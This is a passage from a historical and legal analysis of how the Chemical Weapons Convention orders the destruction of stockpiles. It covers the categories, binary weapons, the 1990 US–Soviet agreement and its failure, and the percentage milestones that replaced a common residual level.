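Schedule 1 includes both nerve agents and sulfur mustard, so both fall into Category 1, and the order of destruction allows Small to destroy its mustard first. Small must have destroyed 45 per cent of its Category 1 weapons by the last interim deadline, after seven years, and 450 tons of mustard would be enough. It would then still have all 300 tons of its nerve agent three years before the final deadline. The Technical Secretariat would know in advance, because a state must list in its annual plans how much of each type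 it will destroy. A state might have an innocent reason to start with mustard, such as a first destruction plant that could handle nothing else.

Measuring by weight made mixtures easier to deal with. Much of the Soviet stock of blister agents was a blend of mustard and lewisite. If tonnages had been adjusted for toxicity, the negotiators would have had to agree on how poisonous each blend was. The Convention requires a state to identify every ingredient and its percentage, then declare the whole mixture under the category of its most toxic ingredient. The order of destruction makes no allowance for dilution, so a ton of a weak mixture presumably counts as much as a ton of pure agent in the same category.

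### Binary weapons

Binary weapons needed a special rule because neither of their two chemicals is the final poison. Delegations had disagreed about how to define the "key component". Some wanted it to mean a chemical that reacts quickly during the munition's flight, helps determine how toxic the product is, has little or no peaceful use and keeps well in storage.

The Convention requires a state to declare which of the two chemicals in a binary weapon is the key component. Paragraph 18 of its rules on destruction then counts that component as the quantity of poison it would produce at a yield of 100 per cent. Suppose a state has 100 tons of a key component that could form 140 tons of nerve agent, and the munition also needs 70 tons of the other component. For the order of destruction, the stockpile counts as 140 tons, and the 70 tons of the other component are not added.

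If the state simply weighed both chemicals, it would count 170 tons. It could then destroy the 70 tons of the other component and claim to have eliminated 41 per cent of its stock. If that component was an ordinary industrial chemical, the state might easily replace it. Under paragraph 18, the state gets no credit for destroying the other component alone. When it destroys 50 tons of the key component, it gets credit for 70 tons of nerve agent and must also destroy 35 tons of the other component. It must destroy any surplus of the other component within two years of the start of destruction operations. Weapons with more than two components follow similar rules.

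A real munition may well produce less than the full yield in flight. If the yield were 80 per cent, the state's binary weapons would deliver 112 tons of nerve agent but count as 140. This gives the state a slight incentive to destroy them before ordinary nerve agent, since it gets credit for more agent than it gives up. But counting the full yield means that nobody has to test the munitions or persuade a government to reveal how well they work.

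### Range, age and leakage

These units were easy to use because inspectors could check weights, volumes and numbers without judging how dangerous each weapon was. The same method also worked for a stock of any composition, which was one of the stated aims of the order of destruction. The percentages apply to each state's own stock, so governments did not have to agree how much of one country's mustard equals a ton of another's nerve agent. They would need such an exchange rate to level out unlike stocks by military value. The OPCW's *Calculation of Residual Production Capacity of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities* (2001) gives production capacity as the unit for former production plants that made Schedule 1 chemicals.

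A stockpile's weight does not show how far its weapons can reach. In 1987 the Soviet Union invited the Conference on Disarmament's delegations to its military facility at Shikhany. An account of the visit in the Conference's documents lists artillery munitions, warheads for tactical missiles, air-launched munitions and chemical agents for close combat. A ton of nerve agent counts the same in any of them, although a missile can carry it far behind the front and a close-combat weapon cannot. A state could therefore destroy its short-range weapons first and remain just as great a threat to a neighbour's cities and airfields.

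The condition of a weapon makes little difference either. States declare the nominal weight of the fill in each munition, so a shell that has lost some of its contents has the same declared fill as a sound one. They must declare the purity of bulk chemicals only if they know it. Age matters mainly for weapons made before 1946, which can fall under separate rules for old chemical weapons. Those made between 1925 and 1946 qualify only if they have deteriorated too far to use, and the OPCW (2000) noted that the Convention gives no criteria for deciding this. For newer weapons, a state gets full credit for destroying even its most corroded shells, so it has an incentive to start with them. This is probably the best order for people living near a depot, because leaking munitions are the most dangerous to store.

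## The US–Soviet destruction agreement of 1990

In June 1990, before the Geneva negotiators had settled on a rule for all states, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to level out their own stocks. Each would cut to 5,000 agent tons, and then to 500 once a global convention was in force. They counted every agent by plain weight, which avoided the disputes over toxicity. The agreement never took effect, and the United States gave up its most contested condition within a year.

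### The Wyoming memorandum

On 23 September 1989, US Secretary of State James Baker and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed a memorandum in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on exchanging data and conducting trial inspections. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1990) reprints the memorandum with the text of the later agreement.

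The exchange had two phases. In the first, due by the end of 1989, each government would tell the other its total stock in agent tons, the names of the chemicals, how much was in munitions and how much in containers, and where its storage, production and destruction sites were. It could withhold some storage locations for a time. Each side would also visit some of the other's weapons sites and two industrial chemical plants. Because the host would choose which ones, the visits would give inspectors experience but reveal little about a government that wanted to hide something.

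The second phase was stricter. At least four months before initialling the global convention, the two governments would give each other a detailed inventory of every store, figures for the capacity of every production plant and their plans for destruction. Each side could then inspect up to five declared sites of its choice and demand up to five challenge inspections almost anywhere on the other's territory. It could demand up to five more challenge inspections while its legislature considered the convention.

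The United States and the Soviet Union would therefore see and check each other's figures before committing themselves. France had complained that other states could not do this. The US and Soviet governments first exchanged data on 29 December 1989, and neither could publish the other's figures without consent.

### Bush's offer and the Soviet reply

Two days after the signing in Wyoming, President George H. W. Bush made an offer to the UN General Assembly, in a speech that the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1989) has published. It had three parts, each with its own condition:

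- The United States would destroy more than 80 per cent of its stock while the global talks continued, if the Soviet Union came down to an equal level and the two agreed on inspections and other terms.
- It would destroy 98 per cent within the first eight years of a global treaty, if the Soviet Union joined.
- It would destroy the last 2 per cent within ten years, once every nation capable of making chemical weapons had signed.

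The 80 per cent cut was a smaller concession by Washington than it seemed. Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to destroy its ageing chemical weapons by 1997, and the Pentagon planned to replace them with a smaller quantity of binary weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Offers Cut in Chemical Arms*, Baker argued that the full binary programme would have left the United States with far more than a fifth of its existing stock. Washington's real concession was therefore to accept a smaller binary arsenal. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, pointed out that the Soviet Union would have to destroy much more. It acknowledged 50,000 tons at the time, while the American stock was thought to be about 30,000.

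Baker was also thinking of third countries. Some developing countries were reluctant to give up their chemical weapons while the superpowers kept theirs, and he said the offer would make that argument impossible.

Shevardnadze replied in the same hall the next day. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Chemical Arms Cuts* reported that the Soviet Union agreed it would have to destroy more than the United States to reach an equal level. The chief Soviet arms control negotiator, Viktor Karpov, said Moscow would eliminate "any amount that we agree on--even 100%". He added that the superpowers should not destroy everything before there was a global ban, but did not explain how to reconcile the two statements.

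Production was the harder issue. The Soviet Union had announced a halt in 1987, the same year the United States resumed production after an 18-year pause. Moscow insisted that any agreement must end American production too, while Baker wanted to reduce the binary programme without ending it. In December 1989, according to the *Soviet Transcript of the Malta Summit*, Bush told Mikhail Gorbachev that the United States could give up binary production once the global convention entered into force, if Moscow accepted in principle the cuts to 20 per cent and then 2 per cent.

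The final agreement went further, because it would stop production as soon as the agreement itself took effect. In the Los Angeles Times article *Accord Reducing Chemical Arms to Be Signed Today*, Charles Flowerree, a former US negotiator, described a compromise in which the United States agreed to end production, as the Soviets wanted, and the Soviets accepted that both sides could keep the last 2 per cent for the time being.

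### What each side had to do

Bush and Gorbachev signed the agreement in Washington on 1 June 1990. It expressed Bush's percentages in tons. A fifth of an American stock of 25,000 to 30,000 tons is 5,000 to 6,000 tons, and 2 per cent is 500 to 600 tons.

| Deadline | Obligation of each side |
|---|---|
| Entry into force of the agreement | Stop producing chemical weapons |
| End of 1992 | Begin destruction |
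| End of 1999 | Have destroyed at least 50 per cent of the declared stock |
| End of 2002 | Hold no more than 5,000 agent tons, at no more than eight storage sites |
| End of the global convention's eighth year | Hold no more than 500 agent tons |

The Soviet Union, with 40,000 tons, would have had to destroy 20,000 in the seven years from 1993 to 1999 and another 15,000 in the next three. Its average pace would have had to rise from about 2,900 tons a year to 5,000. The United States, with 29,000 tons, would have had to go from about 2,100 tons a year to 3,200. The slow start allowed time to build plants. The Soviet Union badly needed that time because protests by local residents had closed its only destruction plant, on the Volga. The Los Angeles Times reported on the day of the signing that this was why Moscow opposed a firm schedule.

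The agreement also required each side to notify the other as early as possible if it found that it could not destroy at least 1,000 agent tons in 1995 or any later year. This threshold was low, since eight years at 1,000 tons a year would have taken the Soviet Union less than a quarter of the way to its target.

If a side fell behind schedule, it had to explain why, and the two governments would consult. The other side never had to destroy its weapons faster than the side that was behind. Like the French stages, this rule kept either side from disarming alone, but it also meant that one side's delay could slow both.

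The text does not define "rate" for this purpose, which matters because the stocks were unequal. If the Soviet Union destroyed only 1,000 tons a year from 1993, or 2.5 per cent of its stock, it would have 30,000 tons left at the end of 2002. The United States would have 19,000 tons left if it matched the Soviet tonnage, and 21,750 if it matched the percentage. The stocks would remain unequal in both cases. A government dissatisfied with the pace could withdraw at six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

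By the end of 2002, the total capacity of each side's empty munitions could not exceed the volume of agent it still held in bulk. A side with all of its 5,000 tons in filled munitions could therefore keep no empty ones, and would have had none ready to fill if it secretly resumed production.

Inspectors would stay permanently at the destruction plants and have regular access to the former production plants. They could visit every declared storage site once a year until the global convention took effect, although these visits would not reveal undeclared weapons. Each government would send the other its destruction plan for the coming year by 30 November and a report on the past year by 15 April.

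Counting by weight alone made the first half of the work easier for the Soviet Union. A chronology published with Cooper's *Inspections on Request* (1990) records Soviet officials saying in August 1990 that 10,000 of their 40,000 tonnes dated from before or during the Second World War and had no value as weapons. Destroying these would have met half of the Soviet target for 1999. The Soviet Union could also have made its final 5,000 tons entirely nerve agent.

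### Equal percentages and equal ceilings

The agreement set a proportional reduction for the first deadline and an equal ceiling for the second. The table applies both kinds of rule to stocks of 29,000 and 40,000 tons, and to the 1,000-ton stock of a third state outside the agreement.

| Agent tons left | United States | Soviet Union | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared stock | 29,000 | 40,000 | 1,000 |
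| Each cuts 50 per cent | 14,500 | 20,000 | 500 |
| Each cuts 80 per cent | 5,800 | 8,000 | 200 |
| Ceiling of 5,000 tons | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Each cuts 98 per cent | 580 | 800 | 20 |
| Ceiling of 500 tons | 500 | 500 | 500 |

A cut of 50 per cent reduces the Soviet lead from 11,000 tons to 5,500, but the Soviet stock remains 1.4 times as large as the American one. The ceiling of 5,000 tons removes the lead by requiring the Soviet Union to destroy 11,000 tons more than the United States. The Soviet Union must destroy 35,000 tons, or 87.5 per cent of its stock, and the United States 24,000 tons, or 83 per cent.

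Between these two states, the choice of rule matters less as the stocks get smaller. If both had cut 80 per cent, the Soviet Union would have kept 2,200 tons more than the United States. At 98 per cent, the difference would have been only 220 tons, which hardly seems worth a dispute. The choice still matters a great deal for the third state at that point, because it has 20 tons under one rule and 500 under the other.

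A ceiling also makes the result less sensitive to the size of the declared stock. If the Soviet Union had declared 50,000 tons, an 80 per cent cut would have left it with 10,000 tons. The ceiling would still have left it with 5,000, and the larger declaration would only have increased the amount it had to destroy.

### The conference in the eighth year

The limit of 500 tons depended on the global convention. It resembled the residual level that West Germany and Italy had proposed, but it bound only the two superpowers. They did not promise to destroy what remained. Instead, they would propose a special conference of the parties to the convention at the end of the eighth year. The conference would determine whether enough states had joined to justify eliminating all remaining stocks over the next two years.

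The White House fact sheets published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990) describe this as speeding up destruction under a global ban. If the convention had entered into force at the beginning of 1993, the 500-ton limit would have applied from the end of 2000, two years before the 5,000-ton limit. The convention actually entered into force in April 1997, so the conference would have met in spring 2005, and the last weapons would have had to be destroyed by spring 2007.

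Bush had originally made the last 2 per cent depend on every capable nation signing. The agreement asked only whether participation was "sufficient", which a conference could decide even if a few states stayed out. But an agreed statement attached to the agreement laid down how the conference would have to vote. A majority of the states present had to be in favour, and that majority had to include every state present that had met three conditions:

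- It had declared officially and publicly to the Conference on Disarmament, before the end of 1991, that it possessed chemical weapons.
- It had signed the convention within 30 days of its opening for signature.
- It had become a party within a year of the convention's entry into force.

In practice, the rule would have given the United States and the Soviet Union a veto, provided they met the deadlines. If a hundred states had attended and 99 had voted for elimination, the United States could still have stopped it. Another state could have gained a veto by admitting in time that it had chemical weapons. The rule gave secretive governments a reason to be open, but it rewarded them with a veto that states without chemical weapons could never have.

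The text does not explain what would happen if the conference decided against elimination. The natural reading is that the two governments could keep their 500 tons until a later decision.

### For and against the last 2 per cent

The main argument for keeping 2 per cent was that some states might stay outside the convention. Scowcroft agreed when reporters suggested that the principle was to keep the 2 per cent as a deterrent while Libya had chemical weapons. France had made much the same case for a security stock, but wanted every party to be allowed one.

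It is debatable whether 500 tons would have deterred anyone. The Los Angeles Times cited an estimate that it takes one ton to cover a mile of front, and 500 tons was half the French threshold of 1,000 tons for military significance, so the remaining American stockpile would have been of little use against a large army. But Washington was worried about countries such as Libya, whose stocks were probably small, and 500 tons might have deterred them.

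The condition could also have given a reluctant state a reason to join, since its signature would help eliminate the last American and Soviet weapons. But this would have had little effect on governments that wanted chemical weapons because of their neighbours. Iran and Iraq, for example, had fought each other for eight years, and neither would have based its decision on 500 tons in the United States.

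The main objection was that two states would keep weapons that all others had to give up. After ten years, a small country that had joined the convention would have no chemical weapons, while the two largest holders might each keep 500 tons for as long as either judged that too few states had joined. Morel had warned against a convention that disarmed weaker states first, and under this arrangement the superpowers might never have disarmed completely. The exception also undermined Baker's argument to the developing countries, because their governments could still point out that the superpowers had kept some of their weapons.

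The condition also set a bad example. If Washington could wait for every capable state to join before destroying its last weapons, any government with a hostile neighbour could do the same, and if several had, each would have been waiting for the others.

These objections carry more weight than the argument for deterrence. The United States had powerful conventional and nuclear forces to deter a country like Libya, and it was asking much weaker states to face the same danger without chemical weapons. The condition also harmed the talks in Geneva. A senior American official told the Los Angeles Times that it was "widely unpopular" with other delegations. The newspaper's editorial *Wiping the Slate Clean* said it had helped delay consensus for about 20 months, and complained that Washington had made itself "headmaster of the proceedings".

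### The withdrawal of May 1991

Bush dropped the condition on 13 May 1991. In a statement published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991), he committed the United States unconditionally to destroying all its chemical weapons within ten years of the convention's entry into force. He also renounced their use for any reason, including retaliation, from the day the convention took effect, and said the United States would propose that all other states do the same.

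The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers to Renounce Use of Chemical Arms* (1991) noted that the new American position largely matched what Karpov had offered in September 1989. An official involved in preparing the position told the newspaper that the recent war against Iraq had created new urgency and a new opportunity. Coalition troops had expected chemical attacks and might not have been prepared for them.

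Iraq did not use chemical weapons against those troops, and the Los Angeles Times argued in its editorial that this made a chemical deterrent harder to justify. But American officials had refused during the war to say whether they would answer a chemical attack in kind, so fear of retaliation may have been one reason for Iraq's restraint. The war is therefore weak evidence for or against a chemical deterrent.

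Bush also proposed that the parties put pressure on states outside the convention by refusing to trade with them in materials for chemical weapons. Unlike the retained stock, this would directly penalize the states that stayed out, and it would give no party a special right.

In *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, urged Bush to reverse the decision, arguing that it would leave the United States exposed to chemical attack. The foundation overlooked the timing, because the renunciation would take effect only with the convention, and destruction could take ten years after that. It also objected that general bans treat responsible countries and likely aggressors alike, which is an objection to the whole convention.

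Once the United States had promised to eliminate all its chemical weapons, there was nothing left for the eighth-year conference to decide. The final Convention does not provide for such a conference, and it requires all possessor states to finish destruction by the same date, regardless of how many other states have joined.

### Why the agreement never entered into force

The agreement was to take effect when the two governments exchanged written acceptances. The White House planned to submit it to Congress, where it needed a simple majority in both houses. The agreement left the details of inspection to a separate document, which the two sides were supposed to complete by the end of 1990. Negotiators worked on this document in Geneva that August, while members of Congress and the Supreme Soviet met there to discuss ratification.

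According to the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, the agreement did not enter into force because the White House and the Kremlin could never agree on the implementing protocol. Khripunov and Parshall (1999), in *US Assistance to Russian Chemical Weapons Destruction*, put more of the responsibility on Moscow. Khripunov was a former Soviet diplomat who had taken part in several arms control negotiations, and Parshall was an American chemist who had worked on studies of the US destruction programme. In their account, the Defence Ministry came to dominate Russian policy on chemical weapons after 1994. Russia then delayed the data it owed under the Wyoming memorandum and did not respond to American efforts to bring the agreement into force.

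The two explanations fit together, since a side that does not want to reveal much can easily block an inspection protocol. Russia also had practical reasons to hesitate. The Soviet Union had broken up at the end of 1991, and the Russian government was short of money and had no plants that could have met the deadlines. It did not approve a national destruction programme until March 1996.

The dispute also affected American aid. Congress allowed money for destroying Russia's chemical weapons only if the president certified, among other things, that Russia was making reasonable progress towards carrying out the 1990 agreement. But Russia could not keep to the agreement without destruction plants, and it needed the money to build them. Russian officials complained that they could not plan around aid that depended on a political judgement of Russia's behaviour.

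After Russia ratified the Convention, its government considered the bilateral agreements to have lost much of their relevance. This view has some merit, because the Convention, unlike the 1990 agreement, required complete elimination. The 1990 agreement also gave the Convention precedence wherever the two conflicted.

The agreement set stricter intermediate limits than the Convention. It would have required Russia to cut its stockpile to 5,000 tons by the end of 2002. The Convention's 45 per cent target for April 2004 would still have allowed Russia about 22,000 tons and the United States about 16,000. Without the agreement, neither country had to level out its stockpile with the other's before both reached zero.

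Russia could not realistically have met the agreement's deadlines in any case. In the autumn of 1999, when it should have destroyed nearly half of its stock, Khripunov and Parshall still put the stock at about 40,000 tons.

### What survived

The Wyoming memorandum had entered into force on signature, so it did not depend on the agreement. The two governments had intended its second phase to inform their decision to sign the Convention, but they carried it out in 1994, more than a year after signing. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Chemical Weapons*, they exchanged data in April and May and held inspections from August to December, after scaling down the inspection plan in 1993. Some of the Russian data were incomplete, inaccurate or inconsistent with earlier declarations, and Russia did not allow the full range of inspection equipment.

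Cooperation on destruction also continued under other arrangements. In July 1992 the United States promised Russia up to $25 million for planning and technical work, as part of a wider programme to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. By January 1999 it had committed $139.6 million. American and Russian scientists jointly tested a Russian method that neutralises nerve agent with another chemical, then mixes the residue with asphalt. At Saratov in 1995, it destroyed 99.99 per cent of the agent. Khripunov and Parshall found that the scientists had generally worked well together and that most of the trouble came from politics and administration.

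By then neither country was making chemical weapons. The production halt that Moscow had bargained for in 1990 had happened without the agreement, and the Convention had made it binding on every party.

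## The Convention's categories and percentage milestones

The final order of destruction is in Part IV(A) of the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Paragraph 15 gives the principles behind it, paragraph 16 sorts the weapons into three categories, and paragraph 17 sets the deadlines. The US–Soviet agreement had combined a percentage with ceilings in tons, but paragraph 17 sets only percentages for the most dangerous weapons. Two unequal stocks therefore never have to become equal before both reach zero, even though paragraph 15 bases the order on levelling out.

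### Four considerations and a principle

According to paragraph 15, the order of destruction takes four things into account:

- the interests of the parties in undiminished security during the destruction period
- confidence-building in the early part of destruction
- the gradual gaining of experience in destroying chemical weapons
- the need for a rule that works for any mix of weapons and any method of destruction

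The paragraph then ends: "The order of destruction is based on the principle of levelling out."

The last three considerations clearly influenced the deadlines. The slow start gives states time to gain experience, and they must finish destroying the easier weapons early, so other states can see progress. A percentage can be applied to a stock of any composition. It is harder to find anything in paragraph 17 that protects a state's security while it disarms.

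The considerations can also conflict. A country without gas masks is safest if the large holders destroy their nerve agent immediately, but a plant whose staff have never handled nerve agent should begin with small quantities. Paragraph 15 does not rank the four, but its wording puts levelling out above them, since the order is "based on" levelling out and only "takes into account" undiminished security. This makes the lack of a definition of levelling out more of a problem.

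### What falls into each category

The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the Convention explains that Category 1 covers Schedule 1 chemicals in bulk containers as well as filled munitions, so nerve agent in a storage tank has the same destruction deadlines as nerve agent in a shell.

Category 2 covers weapons based on chemicals outside Schedule 1, including chemicals that are on none of the Convention's schedules. Phosgene is on Schedule 3 because industry uses it in large quantities, so a phosgene bomb belongs to Category 2.

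Category 3 contains no poison. Besides empty munitions, it includes equipment such as the apparatus for filling shells.

A weapon can change category. If a state declares bombs filled with a new, unlisted chemical and the parties later add that chemical to Schedule 1, the bombs then count as Category 1, according to the U.S. government. Oddly, this gives the state five more years to destroy them just as the other parties recognise how dangerous they are.

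### The deadlines

The table shows the deadlines for a state that was a party to the Convention when it entered into force on 29 April 1997. The steps for Categories 2 and 3 are based on the state starting destruction at the end of the first year, the latest start allowed.

| End of year | Date | Category 1 destroyed | Categories 2 and 3 destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 1998 | No requirement | Destruction begins |
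| 2 | April 1999 | Destruction begins; first plant tested | 25 per cent |
| 3 | April 2000 | At least 1 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 4 | April 2001 | No new requirement | 75 per cent |
| 5 | April 2002 | At least 20 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 7 | April 2004 | At least 45 per cent | – |
| 10 | April 2007 | 100 per cent | – |

Paragraph 17 requires "equal annual increments" and does not mention 25 per cent. A state that began destruction on the first day would therefore have five steps of 20 per cent. States measure each category separately, in the units the Convention gives for it.

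A state's latest starting date for destruction depends on when it joined the Convention, but the percentage milestones and final dates depend on when the Convention itself entered into force. This makes little difference to a state that joined in the first few months, such as Russia, but a great deal to one that joined late. A state that joined in April 2001 could wait until April 2002 to begin destroying its Category 2 weapons, but it would have to finish them on the same day. It could in theory wait until April 2003 to begin on Category 1, but it would need to have destroyed 20 per cent by April 2002, so in practice it would have to start before then.

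A common calendar prevents a state from gaining time by joining late. Without it, a government could have waited four years while its neighbours disarmed, then joined and had ten years of its own. But the calendar leaves little time for a latecomer with a large stockpile. A state that joined in April 2001 with 40,000 tons would have had one year to destroy 8,000 of them. A state that joins after the ten years are over must destroy its weapons as soon as possible, in an order that the Executive Council decides.

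### The slow start

A state that follows the Category 1 milestones exactly destroys 1 per cent of its stock in the first three years, then 9.5 per cent a year in the fourth and fifth years and 12.5 per cent a year in the sixth and seventh. It has to destroy the remaining stock, more than half of the total, in the last three years, at a rate of more than 18 per cent a year.

The most likely reason is that the Soviet Union, the largest holder, had almost nowhere to destroy its weapons. According to the chronology published with Cooper's article, Moscow radio reported in August 1990 that the country still lacked "a broad technical base" for destruction. The head of the Soviet chemical troops, Stanislav Petrov, wanted one or two highly automated plants in thinly populated areas, which would cost about three billion roubles. The Supreme Soviet was still considering five alternative plans.

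In the same period, Soviet officials said that their country had destroyed some 438 tonnes of chemical weapons since 1970. Under the Convention's smallest milestone, one per cent, Russia had three years to destroy 400 of its 40,000 tons. If the two figures count the same thing, that is roughly the amount the Soviet Union had destroyed in twenty years.

A slow start could also help a country that had money and plants. Paragraph 17 requires a state to finish testing its first plant by the end of the second year. If the tests revealed a fault, the state would still have a year to repair it before the 1 per cent deadline, and it could correct the design of its other plants before most of the stock reached them.

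A state with a large stock would sensibly plan to run well ahead of the milestones, because a slow start means it needs more capacity later. If Large, with 40,000 tons, only just met the milestones, it would have to destroy 3,800 tons a year in the fourth and fifth years, 5,000 tons a year in the next two, and 7,333 tons a year in the last three. That final pace is close to the 7,800 tons a year that West Germany and Italy would have required of it, and Large would need the extra plants for only three years. If it worked at an even pace from the end of the third year, it could finish by destroying 5,657 tons a year, with about 29 per cent destroyed by the fifth year and 58 per cent by the seventh.

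For the same reason, meeting a milestone is poor evidence that a state will finish on time. A state that has just reached 45 per cent at the required pace must then work almost 50 per cent faster for three years. Paragraph 17 sets no further milestone during those years. The state's yearly plans and reports would show whether it was falling behind, but it could lawfully hold 55 per cent of its stock until shortly before the final deadline.

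### Why the easier weapons go first

The U.S. government says Categories 2 and 3 have an earlier deadline because these weapons are technically easier to destroy. A plant that cuts up empty shells does not have to drain and neutralise a poison, so a state can open one sooner.

Destroying empty munitions early also limits what a state can do with its bulk agent. Suppose Large keeps 10,000 of its 40,000 tons in storage tanks. After the fifth year it may have no empty shells or bombs left to fill, and would have to make some secretly before it could use this agent. The US–Soviet agreement would have let each side keep enough empty munitions for the agent it still held in bulk. The Convention is stricter on this point, although this does not affect shells that are already full.

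As under the 1989 outline, the most feared weapons last longest. After five years, a state can have destroyed every phosgene bomb and empty shell and still hold 80 per cent of its Category 1 stock. It can also leave its nerve agent until last, as Small could by starting with its mustard. According to the Soviet figures of 1990, a quarter of the 40,000 tonnes was mustard and lewisite, another blister agent, and the rest was nerve agent in munitions. Both blister agents are on Schedule 1, so Russia could meet the 20 per cent milestone by destroying 8,000 tonnes of them and keep all 30,000 tonnes of its nerve agent for five years. If it destroyed the remaining blister agents next, the 22,000 tonnes it could still hold after seven years would all be nerve agent.

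China, Mexico and others had wanted nerve agent destroyed first, and the Convention does nearly the opposite. The technical argument is strong for empty munitions but weaker as a reason to let a state choose freely within Category 1. A different rule, however, would have required the negotiators to reopen how to compare one poison with another.

### Three stocks under the milestones

The next table applies the Category 1 milestones to Large, Middle and Small, assuming all their weapons are in that category. The three together hold 69,000 tons, close to the 72,304 tonnes that eight states eventually declared, according to India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC).

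| Most that may remain, in tons | Large | Middle | Small | Large minus Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40,000 | 28,000 | 1,000 | 39,000 |
| End of year 3 | 39,600 | 27,720 | 990 | 38,610 |
| End of year 5 | 32,000 | 22,400 | 800 | 31,200 |
| End of year 7 | 22,000 | 15,400 | 550 | 21,450 |
| End of year 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all three destroy only the required minimum, Large has 40 times as much as Small on every date before the last. The gap between them shrinks by nearly half in seven years, from 39,000 tons to 21,450, and the gap between Large and Middle shrinks from 12,000 tons to 6,600. The milestones reduce each stock by the same proportion, at an uneven pace, and the stocks do not reach a common level before zero.

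If the smallest useful stock is 1,000 tons, Small loses its deterrent at once, as it would under any proportional rule. If 500 tons are enough, the slow start helps it considerably. It still has 550 tons after seven years and drops below 500 about three months later. Under the old rule of one ninth a year, beginning in the second year, it would have dropped below 500 halfway through the sixth year. The late milestones therefore give a state that already has weapons part of what France wanted from a security stock. But they also allow Large to keep 22,000 tons at the end of the seventh year, compared with 13,333 under the old rule, which is worse for a country that has no chemical weapons.

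### How the residual level disappeared

At one stage the negotiators wrote a common level into the rule. Their 1989 outline had left the figures blank, and in June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on figures for themselves. By 27 August 1991, the rolling text of the Conference on Disarmament contained a limit for every state. Each would destroy its Category 1 weapons in equal yearly amounts until the end of the eighth year, when it could have no more than 500 tonnes or 20 per cent of its declared stock left, whichever was less. It would destroy the remainder in two equal steps over the last two years.

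The figure of 500 tonnes probably came from the US–Soviet agreement, which set the same limit in the same unit for the end of the same year. The agreement had left a conference in the eighth year to decide what the two governments would do with the last 500 tonnes, whereas this passage of the draft required states to destroy them.

Because 20 per cent of 2,500 tonnes is 500 tonnes, the two limits would have brought every state that began with more than 2,500 tonnes down to the same 500. Smaller holders would have ended up lower, so after eight years Small would have had 200 tonnes, while Large and Middle would each have had 500. Small would also have had to start in the first year like everyone else, whereas the West German and Italian proposal would have let it wait.

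The 20 per cent limit was probably meant to stop small holders from waiting. With the 500-tonne limit alone, a state with 400 tonnes could have kept everything until the ninth year. This rule was therefore much better at levelling the large stocks with each other than at protecting a small one. Even so, it would have reduced the ratio between Large and Small from 40:1 to 2.5:1 two years before the end.

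The table compares the draft with the final milestones. It assumes that destruction under the draft begins at the end of the first year.

| Tons left (Large / Middle / Small) | Draft of August 1991 | Final Convention |
|---|---|---|
| End of year 5 | 17,429 / 12,286 / 543 | 32,000 / 22,400 / 800 |
| End of year 7 | 6,143 / 4,429 / 314 | 22,000 / 15,400 / 550 |
| End of year 8 | 500 / 500 / 200 | No new milestone |
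| End of year 9 | 250 / 250 / 100 | No new milestone |
| End of year 10 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Ten months later, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), dated 22 June, dropped the common level and set the milestones of 1, 20, 45 and 100 per cent that are now in the treaty. It also gave states two years to begin destroying Category 1 weapons, up from one in the earlier draft. The rules for Categories 2 and 3 stayed the same. The committee's report of 26 August to the Conference contained the finished Convention.

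The August 1991 draft mentioned levelling out twice. The first mention was in the sentence of the general guidelines that now ends paragraph 15. The second was in the rule for Category 1, where the words "taking into account the principle of levelling out" introduced the yearly cuts and the limit of 500 tonnes. The negotiators deleted the second mention together with the limit, and kept the first unchanged.

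The reasons for these changes have to be inferred, because draft treaties do not record them. One inferred reason is lack of capacity. Under the 1991 rule, Large would have had to destroy about 5,640 tons a year from the second year onwards, and Russia had no plants that could destroy nearly that much. The delegations already saw this danger in August 1991. A footnote to the draft dealt with a state that could not keep to the order of destruction for strictly technical reasons, and also noted that states could make weapons inoperable while waiting to destroy them. The later start and the first milestone of 1 per cent both fit this explanation well.

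But a shortage of plants explains only why the timetable became slower. The negotiators could have postponed the common level to the end of the ninth year, the date Nazarkin had accepted in 1988. Apparently nobody with enough influence still wanted a common level. The United States had given up its plan for keeping the last 2 per cent in May 1991, and France had withdrawn its security stock. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved that July, which left little of the balance between alliances that Moscow had wanted to preserve. A percentage was also easier to apply, because no one had to choose a tonnage without knowing what other states held.

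### What levelling out can still mean

The U.S. government takes levelling out, in the sentence that remained, to mean that states with larger stocks destroy more each year than states with smaller stocks, so that all stocks reach zero together by the end of the tenth year.

This reading is consistent with paragraph 17, and it comes from one of the two governments with the most weapons to destroy. But one party's commentary does not bind the others, and the meaning it offers is very limited. If Large and Small start on the same day and finish on the same day, Large must destroy on average 40 times as much a year as Small. Any rule with a common deadline has this effect, including the rule of one ninth a year, which France had rejected because it levelled the stocks too late. The parties also do not have to finish together, because the tenth year is only the latest date allowed.

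A looser reading of the phrase, as a promise of balanced reduction, fits the concern for undiminished security in the same paragraph but is hard to reconcile with the negotiations. On this reading, every state gives up the same share of its stock by the same dates, no state has to disarm ahead of the others, and the gap in tons narrows at each milestone. But the negotiators used levelling out to mean making stocks equal, which equal percentages did not achieve. When Nazarkin accepted levelling out by the penultimate year of destruction, he was accepting a deadline for equal stocks, which a schedule of equal percentages would not need.

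The sentence is more likely left over from earlier drafts. In August 1991 it introduced a rule that actually would have brought the large stocks to one level. The negotiators then removed the rule but kept the introduction, perhaps because delegations that had argued for levelling out would have objected to losing the words as well. There is no direct evidence for that motive, and the negotiators may simply have overlooked the sentence.

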